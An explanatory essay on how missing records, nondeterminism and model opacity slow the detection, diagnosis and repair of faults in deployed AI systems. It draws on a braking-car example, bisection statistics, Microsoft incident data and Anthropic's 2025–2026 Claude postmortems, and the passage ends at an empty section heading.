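# How untraceable decisions slow fault-finding, robustness monitoring and accident investigation in deployed AI systems

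## What makes a decision traceable, and where the delay comes from

AI systems now approve loans, read medical scans, brake cars and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. When one makes a mistake, somebody has to notice it, find the cause, repair the fault and check that the repair works. This goes faster when the decision is traceable, meaning that someone who was not there can later follow its path from input to action. Many decisions by AI systems are not traceable, sometimes because nobody kept the records, and sometimes because nobody can read the computation inside the model that produced the output, even when the records are complete. Better logging fixes the first problem but does little for the second, so it matters which one is delaying an investigation.

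### Ordinary programs and neural networks

In one older emergency braking system, a programmer wrote a rule by hand that applies the brakes if the car will reach an object in less than four seconds. When a car with this program brakes for no good reason, an engineer checks the error log to see which branch of the program ran and with what values. The engineer finds that one line treats kilometres per hour as miles per hour, so the program overestimates the car's speed and brakes too early. After the engineer corrects the line and reruns the same case, the car no longer brakes. The engineer could find the fault by reading the code because the line that caused the behaviour was also a written statement of the rule.

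Large conventional programs can be much harder to follow. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes climate models full of local fixes that work but have no theoretical justification. In cosmology, coding errors went unnoticed in standard software until scientists compared the results of two packages. Still, each of those errors was in the code, and a person who found it could recognise it as an error.

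A neural network has no such line. The perceptron, an early version of the network's basic unit, multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the products. The output is 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, the rule is easy to read from the weights. Modern networks stack such units in many layers, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large set of examples. No developer writes the behaviour down, as Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, a study of driver-assistance software. Code review and code-coverage tests, which car makers rely on for ordinary safety software, therefore don't examine the weights that determine the behaviour.

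The size of language models also makes their decisions hard to trace. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, gives 117 million parameters (mostly weights) for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and 1 trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in 2025. Looking at one parameter per second without stopping would take a person nearly four years for GPT-1 and more than 31,000 years for Kimi K2.

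Even patiently tracing a neural network's arithmetic would not reveal the rule behind its decision. Creel argues that an observer with the input and the weights could trace every neuron's response to an image and so predict how the network will classify it. The observer would still not know why the network got the image right, or how much each neuron contributed. In the hand-written brake, by contrast, following the arithmetic is enough to find the reason for a decision.

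### Four things an investigator needs

In an invented example, a car has a newer automatic brake modelled on SMIRK, a research prototype that Borg and colleagues describe. When a radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the program sends a camera image to a neural network trained to detect pedestrians. A separate check, the "safety cage", rejects images that look too unlike the training data. The car brakes if the network reports a pedestrian and the cage accepts the image. On a wet road at dusk, the car, one of a large fleet, brakes hard with nobody in front of it, and the van behind runs into it. SMIRK's developers consider such false alarms the system's main hazard, ahead of missed pedestrians, because a driver can still brake for a person the system misses.

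The investigator needs to know exactly what was running in the car. A provenance record shows which data, model version, settings and software produced a decision. Without one, the investigator may have a picture of the road but not know which model to test it on. For example, one planned version of SMIRK would retrain its network inside each car every night, so the network that made a braking decision one day could be gone the next unless somebody saved a copy. Without a provenance record, the investigator also can't tell which other cars have the same fault, or trace the wrong output back to the training images behind it, a step that Borg and colleagues call fundamental to finding root causes after an accident.

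A run record is a log of what the system received, produced and did at each step of one run. Here it would hold the radar reading, the camera image, the verdict of the safety cage, the output of the network and the brake command. Without it, a dented bumper could have several explanations. The network may have mistaken a reflection for a person, or the cage may have passed an image that it should have rejected. A coding error may have triggered the brakes without any pedestrian report, or the driver may have braked and forgotten it. Run records tend to break off where data passes from one component or company to another. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, therefore argue that developers should record the whole chain of inputs, decisions and effects across connected systems, not only what happens inside the model. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) applies the idea to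 the recommendation software of a large online platform and lists the points where decisions can be traced no further.

Replay means running the same system again from the same state to see whether the failure recurs and what changes it. For example, an investigator gives the stored image to the stored network, and it falsely detects a pedestrian again. The detection disappears when the investigator paints out the reflection of a traffic light, but remains when they paint out a lamp post instead. This is evidence that the reflection contributed to the error, and the investigator can get it without examining the network's weights. If replay is impossible, the run record still contains the false detection, but the investigator has no more reason to suspect the reflection than the lamp post.

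Replaying a decision is fairly easy for a fixed image and a fixed network, but harder for systems that make random choices, as language models do when they pick each next word. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) lists what an operator would have to store, including the source of the randomness, the exact model and hardware, and the state of any outside data the system read. According to Mahale, most monitoring tools already capture enough to put the steps of a run in order, but not enough to replay one step while keeping the rest unchanged. Developers can make the randomness reproducible with no extra effort when they design the system, but they can't add this later.

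Mahale shows why the random draws matter with a toy system of four steps. The first and third steps have no effect on the outcome, the second is a decisive lookup, and the fourth copies the lookup nine times out of ten. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth steps, each of which is 0 or 1, and in the run under study it is 1. If an investigator redoes the lookup and lets all later steps draw afresh, the outcome falls by 0.5 on average. Redoing the first step this way also lowers it by 0.5, because the lookup gets a fresh draw too. If the investigator instead reuses the original random draws for the later steps, the first step shows an effect of exactly 0 and the lookup keeps its 0.5. But in about one run in ten, the fourth step reverses the lookup, their influences cancel, and the lookup also shows an effect of 0. The system was built for this demonstration, and nobody knows how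 often such cancellation happens in deployed systems.

Replay cannot supply an internal account, which is a correct description of the computation inside the model that led to the output. The investigator knows that the reflection set off the brakes, but not whether the model was responding to its upright shape, its colour or its contrast with the dark road. Without knowing this, the investigator can only learn which other scenes will trigger the fault by trying more images, and engineers may stop the network from braking for reflections while leaving it just as likely to brake for a mannequin in a shop window. A plausible but wrong account leads to the wrong repair. Experiments are needed to determine whether today's explanation methods are good enough to speed up diagnosis.

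Investigators would still need the records even if they had an internal account. Creel gives the example of telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. A scientist could understand the algorithm and the code perfectly and still miss this fault, because it occurs in one run on one piece of hardware.

### Traceability, explainability and transparency

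Writers on AI often use traceability, transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably, and those who separate them do so in different ways. *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, links transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how the system made a decision, and interpretability to why it did and what the output means to the user. The European Union's ethics guidelines put both traceability and explainability under transparency. According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), the guidelines call for other measures, such as traceability, when nobody can explain a model's output. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, deliberately merges traceability with comprehensibility, while *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) separates reconstructing how a system used its data from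 interpreting its decisions. Hohensinner and colleagues use traceability to mean linking a language model's output to its training data. Mahale notes that the EU's AI Act requires traceability in its logging article but never defines it.

Because traceability has so many meanings, a supplier can promise it and deliver a list of version numbers. Here the word covers all four parts: provenance record, run record, replay and internal account. A decision can have only some of them. An explanation is any statement or picture that someone offers as the reason for an output, right or wrong. It counts as an internal account only if it describes the computation correctly. Transparency means how much the developer or operator lets other people see.

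### Opacity, secrecy, missing records and complexity

"Black box" is just as loose a term. The investigator of the wet-road collision may be stuck because the manufacturer has the image, the weights and the test results but refuses to hand them over. That is secrecy, and a contract, a regulator or a court can end it. The investigator may instead be stuck because the car overwrote the image the same night. A court can't recover the lost image, so the only remedy is to keep such records in future.

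Complexity is a different obstacle. Even when the manufacturer hands over everything, that can mean hundreds of thousands of lines of code from several suppliers. A specialist can understand each line, but there are too many for one person to get through. More experts, better tools and more time will solve this. A network is opaque in the strict sense when experts have the complete trace of its arithmetic and still cannot tell what it responded to. The remedies for opacity are research into how models work internally, or a simpler model.

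Two common classifications of opacity have no category for missing records, although a lost image is as unavailable to an investigator as a secret one. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarizes Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which distinguishes deliberate concealment, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and human reasoning. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) uses the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's classification, which consists of secrecy, complexity that experts can deal with, and a "natural" opacity inherent in some deep learning.

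Researchers disagree about how much opacity is unavoidable. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats opacity as a lasting property of large models and warns that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a particular output. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that organisations choose their algorithms, that readable models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones, and that an operator who pleads opacity may be avoiding accountability. This argument is persuasive for a lender, who can often score applicants with a short formula. It is weaker for the braking car, because deep networks made machine vision in vehicles substantially more accurate, and no hand-written rule recognises pedestrians nearly as well.

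### Three delays and a simple model of harm

The time to detect runs from the first occurrence of a fault until someone knows that something is wrong, and it depends on the type of error. When SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver brakes or the car hits someone, and either event can alert the developers. False alarms leave no such signal, so Borg and colleagues suggest letting drivers report them with a feedback button or voice control.

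The time to diagnose runs from detection until someone has established the cause. The time to a verified fix runs from then until engineers have made a repair and shown that it works. In the hand-written brake, the repair took one line. A neural network usually needs retraining, for instance with extra pictures of wet roads. Machine-learning engineers have a saying that "changing anything changes everything", and the new pictures can shift the network's behaviour on scenes that have nothing to do with rain. Nobody can tell from the new weights whether this has happened, so every retrained network has to go through all the tests again.

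A simple formula connects the three delays to their cost:

expected harm = harmful events per day × (days to detect + days to diagnose + days to a verified fix)

Suppose the braking fault causes two collisions a day across the fleet. The manufacturer takes ten days to notice and, once it knows the cause, two weeks to repair and test the network. These numbers are invented.

| | One-week diagnosis | Eight-week diagnosis |
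|---|---|---|
| Days to detect | 10 | 10 |
| Days to diagnose | 7 | 56 |
| Days to a verified fix | 14 | 14 |
| Total days | 31 | 80 |
| Collisions, at two a day | 62 | 160 |

The slower diagnosis leads to 98 more collisions. The formula gives the same result whatever caused the extra seven weeks, but the manufacturer should consider the cause. If the cars stored no images, the engineers may have spent that time on a test track trying to reproduce the fault, and a run record would have saved most of it. If they replayed the right image on the first morning and then spent weeks testing altered versions to work out what the network was reacting to, more logging would have saved almost no time.

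Slow diagnosis also matters less when detection is very slow. If the manufacturer took 200 days to notice the fault, an eightfold increase in diagnosis time would raise the total from 442 to 540 collisions, an increase of only about a fifth.

Operators of ordinary software have used this kind of sum for years. In *Know thy enemy*, a guide from Google's reliability engineers, Brown estimates expected yearly losses by adding the mean times to detect and repair a failure, then multiplying by the frequency of failures and the share of users affected. The only real change here is to split repair into diagnosis and verified fix. Brown warns readers not to treat such figures as precise and asks only that inputs be of the right order of magnitude. Davidovič, another Google engineer, used simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE* to show that mean recovery times are a poor basis for decisions or for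 spotting trends. The formula is therefore better for thinking through one fault than for judging whether a company is getting faster at repairs.

It also assumes that the rate of harm stays constant. If the number of cars with the faulty network doubles after four weeks, the total rises from 62 to 68 collisions with the one-week diagnosis, and from 160 to 264 with the eight-week diagnosis. A dry summer would lower the totals.

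Most importantly, an operator can act before anyone knows the cause. If the manufacturer switches off automatic braking on the day it notices the problem, the fault causes 20 collisions however long the diagnosis takes. The manufacturer could also return to an earlier version of the network if its provenance records identify one without the fault. Switching off automatic braking, though, leaves real pedestrians who step into the road without its protection for 21 days with the quick diagnosis and 70 days with the slow one.

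## From a wrong output to its cause

To fix a wrong output, an engineer usually reproduces the failure, isolates the conditions that cause it, locates the part or change responsible, repairs it, and checks that the repair has not broken anything else. Each of these five steps is quick in the hand-written brake, because the same speed and distance trigger the same false alarm every time, but any of them can go wrong in a learned system.

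### Reproducing the failure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

In practice, repeating a request to a model often doesn't reproduce its output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". More differences followed later in the text.

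The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server groups requests from different users into batches, and it may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The numerical differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model writes, and that token affects the rest of the text.

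Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results varied most for a small model that reasons at length before it answers. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points for its accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. On a set of 500 problems, its accuracy varied by only 1 point, so much of the 9-point variation is due to the small size of the first test. Using 32 bits per number instead of 16 removed nearly all the variation.

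Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues point to the timing of the many threads that a graphics chip runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got identical results down to the last bit. It attributes the changes to batch size, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adopts that explanation. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size as well as the hardware, so their measurements fit both explanations. The cause matters to an investigator because no practical log could capture thread timing, whereas an operator can easily log the batch size or remove its influence.

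Thinking Machines Lab did the latter by rewriting the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode that the developers of the serving software SGLang added later in September 2025. Unrepeatable answers at temperature 0 are thus mostly a matter of engineering and speed, and have little to do with whether anyone can interpret the model. But a customer who reaches a model over the internet usually can't choose the slower mode. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that providers may replace the model behind an unchanged name, in which case the customer is unknowingly trying to reproduce the failure on a different system.

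### Locating a change that only shifts the error rate

To isolate a fault, an engineer changes one thing and sees whether the failure goes away. This works poorly when the failure is rare and random. If a prompt produces a wrong answer 4% of the time, and the engineer deletes a sentence and gets a right answer, that is very weak evidence that the sentence caused the failure, because the original prompt would have produced a right answer 96% of the time.

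The same problem affects the search for the change that introduced a fault. Software teams usually search by bisection, which *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes for large systems. An engineer starts with an old version that works, a new one that fails, and a test that tells them apart. They test the version halfway between, keep the half of the history that must contain the faulty change, and repeat.

Suppose eight changes to an AI service have raised its error rate from 2% to 4%, and one of them caused the whole rise. If the fault were deterministic, so that the same input always failed on a faulty version and never on a sound one, an engineer could find the change responsible in three runs by testing the version after the fourth change, then the one after the second or sixth, then one more.

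With error rates of 2% and 4%, a single run says almost nothing, because both versions usually give the right answer. The engineer has to run each version many times and compare the rates. How many times depends on two tolerances for error. A significance level of 5% means that, if two versions are equally good, the engineer has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring them different. A power of 80% means that, if the rates really are 2% and 4%, the engineer has an 80% chance of noticing. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a standard formula:

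n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of runs per version, and p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for 5% significance, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. In the example this gives

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,138

*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly different version, which yields 1,141. The engineer measures the version from before the eight changes once and uses that result as the baseline for all three rounds. That makes four versions at about 1,140 runs each, or about 4,550 runs in total, compared with three for a deterministic fault.

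| Situation | Runs per version | Runs in all |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is deterministic | 1 | 3 |
| Errors rise from 2% to 4%, 80% power in each round | 1,138 | about 4,550 |
| Errors rise from 2% to 4%, 80% power for the whole search | about 1,700 | about 6,800 |
| Errors rise from 2% to 3%, 80% power in each round | about 3,820 | about 15,300 |

The third row is there because the 80% applies to each round separately. If the first of the eight changes caused the fault, all three versions the engineer tests contain it, and the engineer has to notice it three times in a row. If the rounds are independent, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The last row shows how quickly the number of runs needed grows as the difference shrinks. Hickey and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, halving the difference quadruples that number.

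At one minute per run, 4,550 runs take just over three days if done one after another. If each run is an hour-long task for an AI agent, they take more than six months. A company with enough computers can spend money to save time by doing the runs in parallel, but a person or a program still has to judge whether each output is wrong.

The formula also assumes that the engineer knows roughly how large the rise is, that the error rates stay constant during the test, and that the runs are independent. Runs that repeat the same prompts are often not independent, because a hard prompt tends to fail again and again. Ten answers to each of 114 prompts therefore carry less information than answers to 1,140 different prompts. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, reports that margins of error that allow for such repetition can be more than three times as wide as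 the usual ones. It also reports that a two-point gap on a test of a few thousand questions is often noise. The 1,138 runs above are enough for scores near 2%, but scores near 50% vary far more, and the formula requires about 9,800 runs per version to tell 48% from 50%.

Two methods can reduce the number of test runs needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for paired tests, in which both versions answer the same questions. Pairing saves runs when the two versions tend to fail on the same questions. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) describes a tool that assigns each change a probability of being the culprit and updates it after every run. In a worked example with four changes, the fault appears in 20% of runs before the culprit is introduced and 80% afterwards. Each change starts at 25%. After a single failure on the second-oldest version, the two oldest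 changes rise to 40% each and the two newest fall to 10% each. The tool then tests the version expected to provide the most information. It doesn't need the error rates in advance, but it assumes a single culprit and independent runs.

Such methods work better when each run gives more information. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar method on 13,600 test failures at Google, about 40% of which were random and had no culprit. When there was a culprit, the method identified the right change in about 97.5% of cases, compared with about 96.1% for plain bisection with one run per version. The Google tests could fail without a fault but would not pass with one, so a single pass cleared a version and everything before it. When a fault instead raises the error rate from 2% to 4%, a single pass can't clear a version, because it lowers the odds that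 the version contains the fault by only about 2%. A failure only doubles those odds. A better search method reduces the number of runs needed, but not to anywhere near three.

Even a search that correctly finds the change that triggered a failure can miss the underlying fault, because one component may have been compensating for a fault in another. Suppose the pedestrian network in the braking car has always mistaken certain reflections for people, but the safety cage happened to reject those images. An engineer then loosens the cage so that the car can also brake at dusk, and the false alarms begin. Bisection correctly identifies the change to the cage. Undoing that change stops the false alarms, but the car can no longer brake at dusk, and the network still has its fault, which a later change could expose again.

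### Repairing the fault and checking the repair

After correcting the hand-written brake, the engineer reran the case that had failed. With a 4% error rate, a pass proves very little, since the case would probably have passed before the repair too. The engineer needs another large sample to show that the rate is back at 2%.

Checking for side effects takes more test images, because retraining for wet roads can also change how the network handles other scenes. If the engineers want to be sure that errors have not risen from 2% to 4% in any of 20 kinds of scene, they need about 1,140 images for each kind, or nearly 23,000 in total. If they test each kind at the 5% significance level, they should expect one false alarm on average even when the new network performs the same as the old one on all of them. They then have to investigate the false alarm or use a stricter significance level, which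 requires more images.

### What Microsoft's incident records show

If opaque models delay repairs, the delay should appear in the records of companies that run them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from its other cloud services. The generative AI services include the one that offers OpenAI's GPT models.

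| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents detected by people rather than automatic monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-detected incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |

Mitigation took about 1.7 times as long for the AI services. Mitigation time ends when the harm stops, which can be well before anyone has found the cause. Engineers often just returned to an earlier version or improvised a remedy, such as blocking one troublesome customer. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents studied in depth, but code changes ended only 7.6% of them.

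These figures are weak evidence of the effects of opacity, because only 14.5% of the severe incidents in that sample involved invalid outputs, and about a quarter of those were malfunctions of the filters that screen prompts and answers. In 49.8% the service was slow or failing, and in 35.7% a deployment went wrong, which happens to ordinary cloud services too. The researchers sorted the causes into infrastructure, configuration, code bugs, operator errors and misuse by customers, none of which is a fault in what a model had learned.

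If the opacity of invalid outputs explained the whole gap, and all other AI incidents took the same 0.65 units as incidents elsewhere, incidents with invalid outputs would have to average about 3.9 units, six times as long. This estimate is rough because it applies a share from the severe incidents to all of them. An average that high is possible, but Chen and colleagues found longer mitigation times for the AI services at every level of severity and for every type of remedy, which suggests that something broader was slowing them down.

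There are many possible explanations. Of the AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and their monitors were less varied and often adapted from other kinds of service. Poor monitoring also slows the later stages of incident response. Engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had raised them, partly because the alert often came with a troubleshooting guide. Quick improvised fixes ended 54.7% of incidents in other services but only 22.4% in the AI services.

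Opacity may still have contributed. When a model returns nonsense, the server records a successful request, so the fault often goes unnoticed until a user spots it. The cause can be a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a code defect or a badly written prompt, and the text may not reveal which. The in-depth sample might also underrepresent such cases, because it includes only incidents with a detailed account of the cause. Isolating the effect of opacity would require comparing mitigation times for invalid outputs and outages within the same AI services. Chen and colleagues break the times down by severity, method of detection and type of remedy, but not by symptom.

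### Claude in August and September 2025

The AI company Anthropic has published two unusually detailed postmortems, or accounts of what went wrong and how engineers fixed it. They cover six problems in its Claude models and in Claude Code, its programming agent.

| Problem | First complaints | Investigation opened | Problem in place | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Early August 2025 | Late August | 5 August to 4 September | 30 |
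| Stray characters appeared in answers | No separate date | Late August | 25 August to 2 September | 8 |
| The most probable token went missing | No separate date | Late August | 25 or 26 August to 4–12 September | 9–18 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | Soon after 4 March 2026 | Early March | 4 March to 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | No separate date | Already open | 26 March to 10 April | 15 |
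| Claude Code had to keep its texts short | No separate date | Already open | 16 April to 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. Users began to complain early that month, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

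By then there were two more faults. On 25 August, engineers deployed a wrong setting that occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. At about the same time, a change to the software that selects tokens introduced another fault. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. After one request went to a wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too, so some users had consistently bad results while others noticed nothing.

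Engineers removed the setting behind the stray characters on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, although the correction did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud until 16 September. In the 30 days before the routing fix, more than three weeks passed before anyone opened an investigation, and finding and fixing the error took roughly another week. A quicker diagnosis would have saved only a few days, but those were the worst days, because the share of affected requests had risen as much as twentyfold.

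Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault in the middle of an answer may not affect the result. Another was that the evaluations were noisy. If the routing error had raised an error rate from 2% to 2.8%, detecting it with the tolerances used above would have taken more than 5,700 runs per version. Even then, the test questions would have had to go through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

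Engineers also had trouble getting access to the failed conversations. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when staff may read users' conversations with Claude, especially those not submitted as feedback. The rules protected users but kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. The difficulty was limited access to records that might have helped, rather than missing records or an unreadable model.

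The missing token was the hardest of the three to trace. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token when running on Google's TPU chips at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. They later found what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch between operations using 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. On 26 August they deployed a fix and removed the workaround, which had been masking a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. A search through recent changes would have led to the August fix, even though the defective method was in another piece of software.

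Reproducing the bug was just as difficult. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers undid the change for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. On 9 September, the developer Willison (2025) quoted a notice in which Anthropic described the problem as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added another model, Opus 3, to those listed as affected in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

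### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes similar confusion the following spring. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before acting, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March. It took a month to decide that the trade-off was wrong, and restored the higher setting on 7 April. Little of this delay was due to a hidden cause, since Anthropic had announced the change inside the product and its own tests had shown slightly worse results.

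The change of 26 March was a bug. Engineers wanted to save money by deleting Claude's old reasoning from a session once, after the user had been away for more than an hour, but the program instead deleted it at every later turn. Claude kept working but no longer had its reasons for earlier decisions, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The deletions also interfered with the temporary storage that makes repeated requests cheaper, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

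The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

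Meanwhile, some users suspected a change that hid Claude's reasoning from the screen. An engineer on the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, answered that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning. In another exchange, a user supplied the identifiers of five feedback reports, which allowed bcherny to read the conversations. Usage data showed that every request had asked for a high level of reasoning, so the lower default could not be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. The engineer now suspected the mechanism that decides how much to reason at each turn, but the five reports had not established the cause.

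In the last of the six problems, a fix for one fault caused another. The new model Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so engineers added an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April. During the wider investigation, engineers removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The engineers had only added two readable sentences, without changing the model's weights, but they could not tell from reading the sentences that Claude would become worse at programming.

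In all six cases, the cause lay in the software and settings around the model, and engineers found it without reading the model's weights. An explanation of the model's internal workings would have done little to speed up these diagnoses. Testing the exact public version and having easier access to failed conversations might have saved days. The model still made the faults harder to notice, because Claude went on producing plausible work of lower quality. A conventional program that lost part of its working data at every step would probably have crashed or reported an error.

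## Whether explanations and access to a model's internals speed up diagnosis

The Claude faults lay outside the models, but an AI system can also go wrong because of something its model has learned. In the wet-road collision, replay can show that a reflection triggered the brakes, but only an account of the network's internals can show which feature of the reflection the network responded to.

An account of how a model reached a decision could come from attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output, or from interpretability methods, which try to read the activity inside the network. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. To find out whether any of these saves time, researchers would have to give two groups of engineers the same fault and the same records, give only one group the extra tool, and compare how long they take.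 Published experiments mostly measure how often an investigator finds the cause with a fixed amount of effort, which is easier to test.

### Attribution maps

A feature-attribution method scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output. For an image, software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. The simplest method measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If S is the network's pedestrian score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's attribution is the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels, whereas painting out objects one at a time requires a new run for each. In the braking case, a heat map might point the investigator directly to the reflection.

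The map can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. Suppose the pedestrian score is S = min(1, r + p), where r is the strength of the reflection and p is the strength of a signpost beside it, and both equal 1. The score is then 1, and it stays at 1 if either object becomes slightly dimmer. Both derivatives are therefore 0, so the map highlights neither object, although removing both would reduce the score to 0. Painting out one object at a time also fails to reveal their effect, because the other object keeps the score at 1.

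Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this mistake. The method adds the objects to the scene in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. Here each object raises it by 1 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second, so each gets 0.5. But 20 objects can form more than a million combinations, so software usually tries only a sample. The results also depend on what someone decides the road should look like where an object is missing.

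Even a good heat map shows only where the network responded, so the map over the reflection looks the same whether the network responded to a shape or a colour.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find spurious cues, which accompany the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with it. They added known cues to the data, trained models that demonstrably relied on those cues, and tried three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, a measure of how much a model uses concepts chosen by the user, and a ranking of training examples by their influence. None worked well when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The attribution maps also sometimes pointed to spurious cues in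 models that did not rely on them.

A false alarm of this kind is worse for an investigation than no answer, because engineers may spend weeks retraining a network to ignore something it never used. An investigator who already suspects reflections could check with a map, but painting out the reflection and rerunning the network is a better check because it shows directly whether the detection goes away.

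### Whether people catch more errors in a model they can read

Some models, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, can be understood without a separate explanation, and one might expect their users to notice mistakes sooner. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a simple model that predicts New York apartment prices. The researchers varied the number of features the model used and whether participants saw its formula or only its predictions. They measured how well participants could predict the model's output, how far they departed from its advice, and whether they caught its errors.

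People who saw the formula of a model with few features were better at predicting what it would do. But people who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, for example on an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers think this was probably due to information overload, because participants who were busy with the formula paid less attention to the odd apartment.

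The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and they were not asked to find the cause of a fault. Noticing bad predictions affects how quickly a fault is detected, so the experiment gives reason to doubt that readable models speed up detection. Such models may still speed up diagnosis, because an engineer diagnosing a fault needs to work out what the model will do on other inputs, which is closer to the task that the readable formula made easier.

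### Turning a network's activity into words

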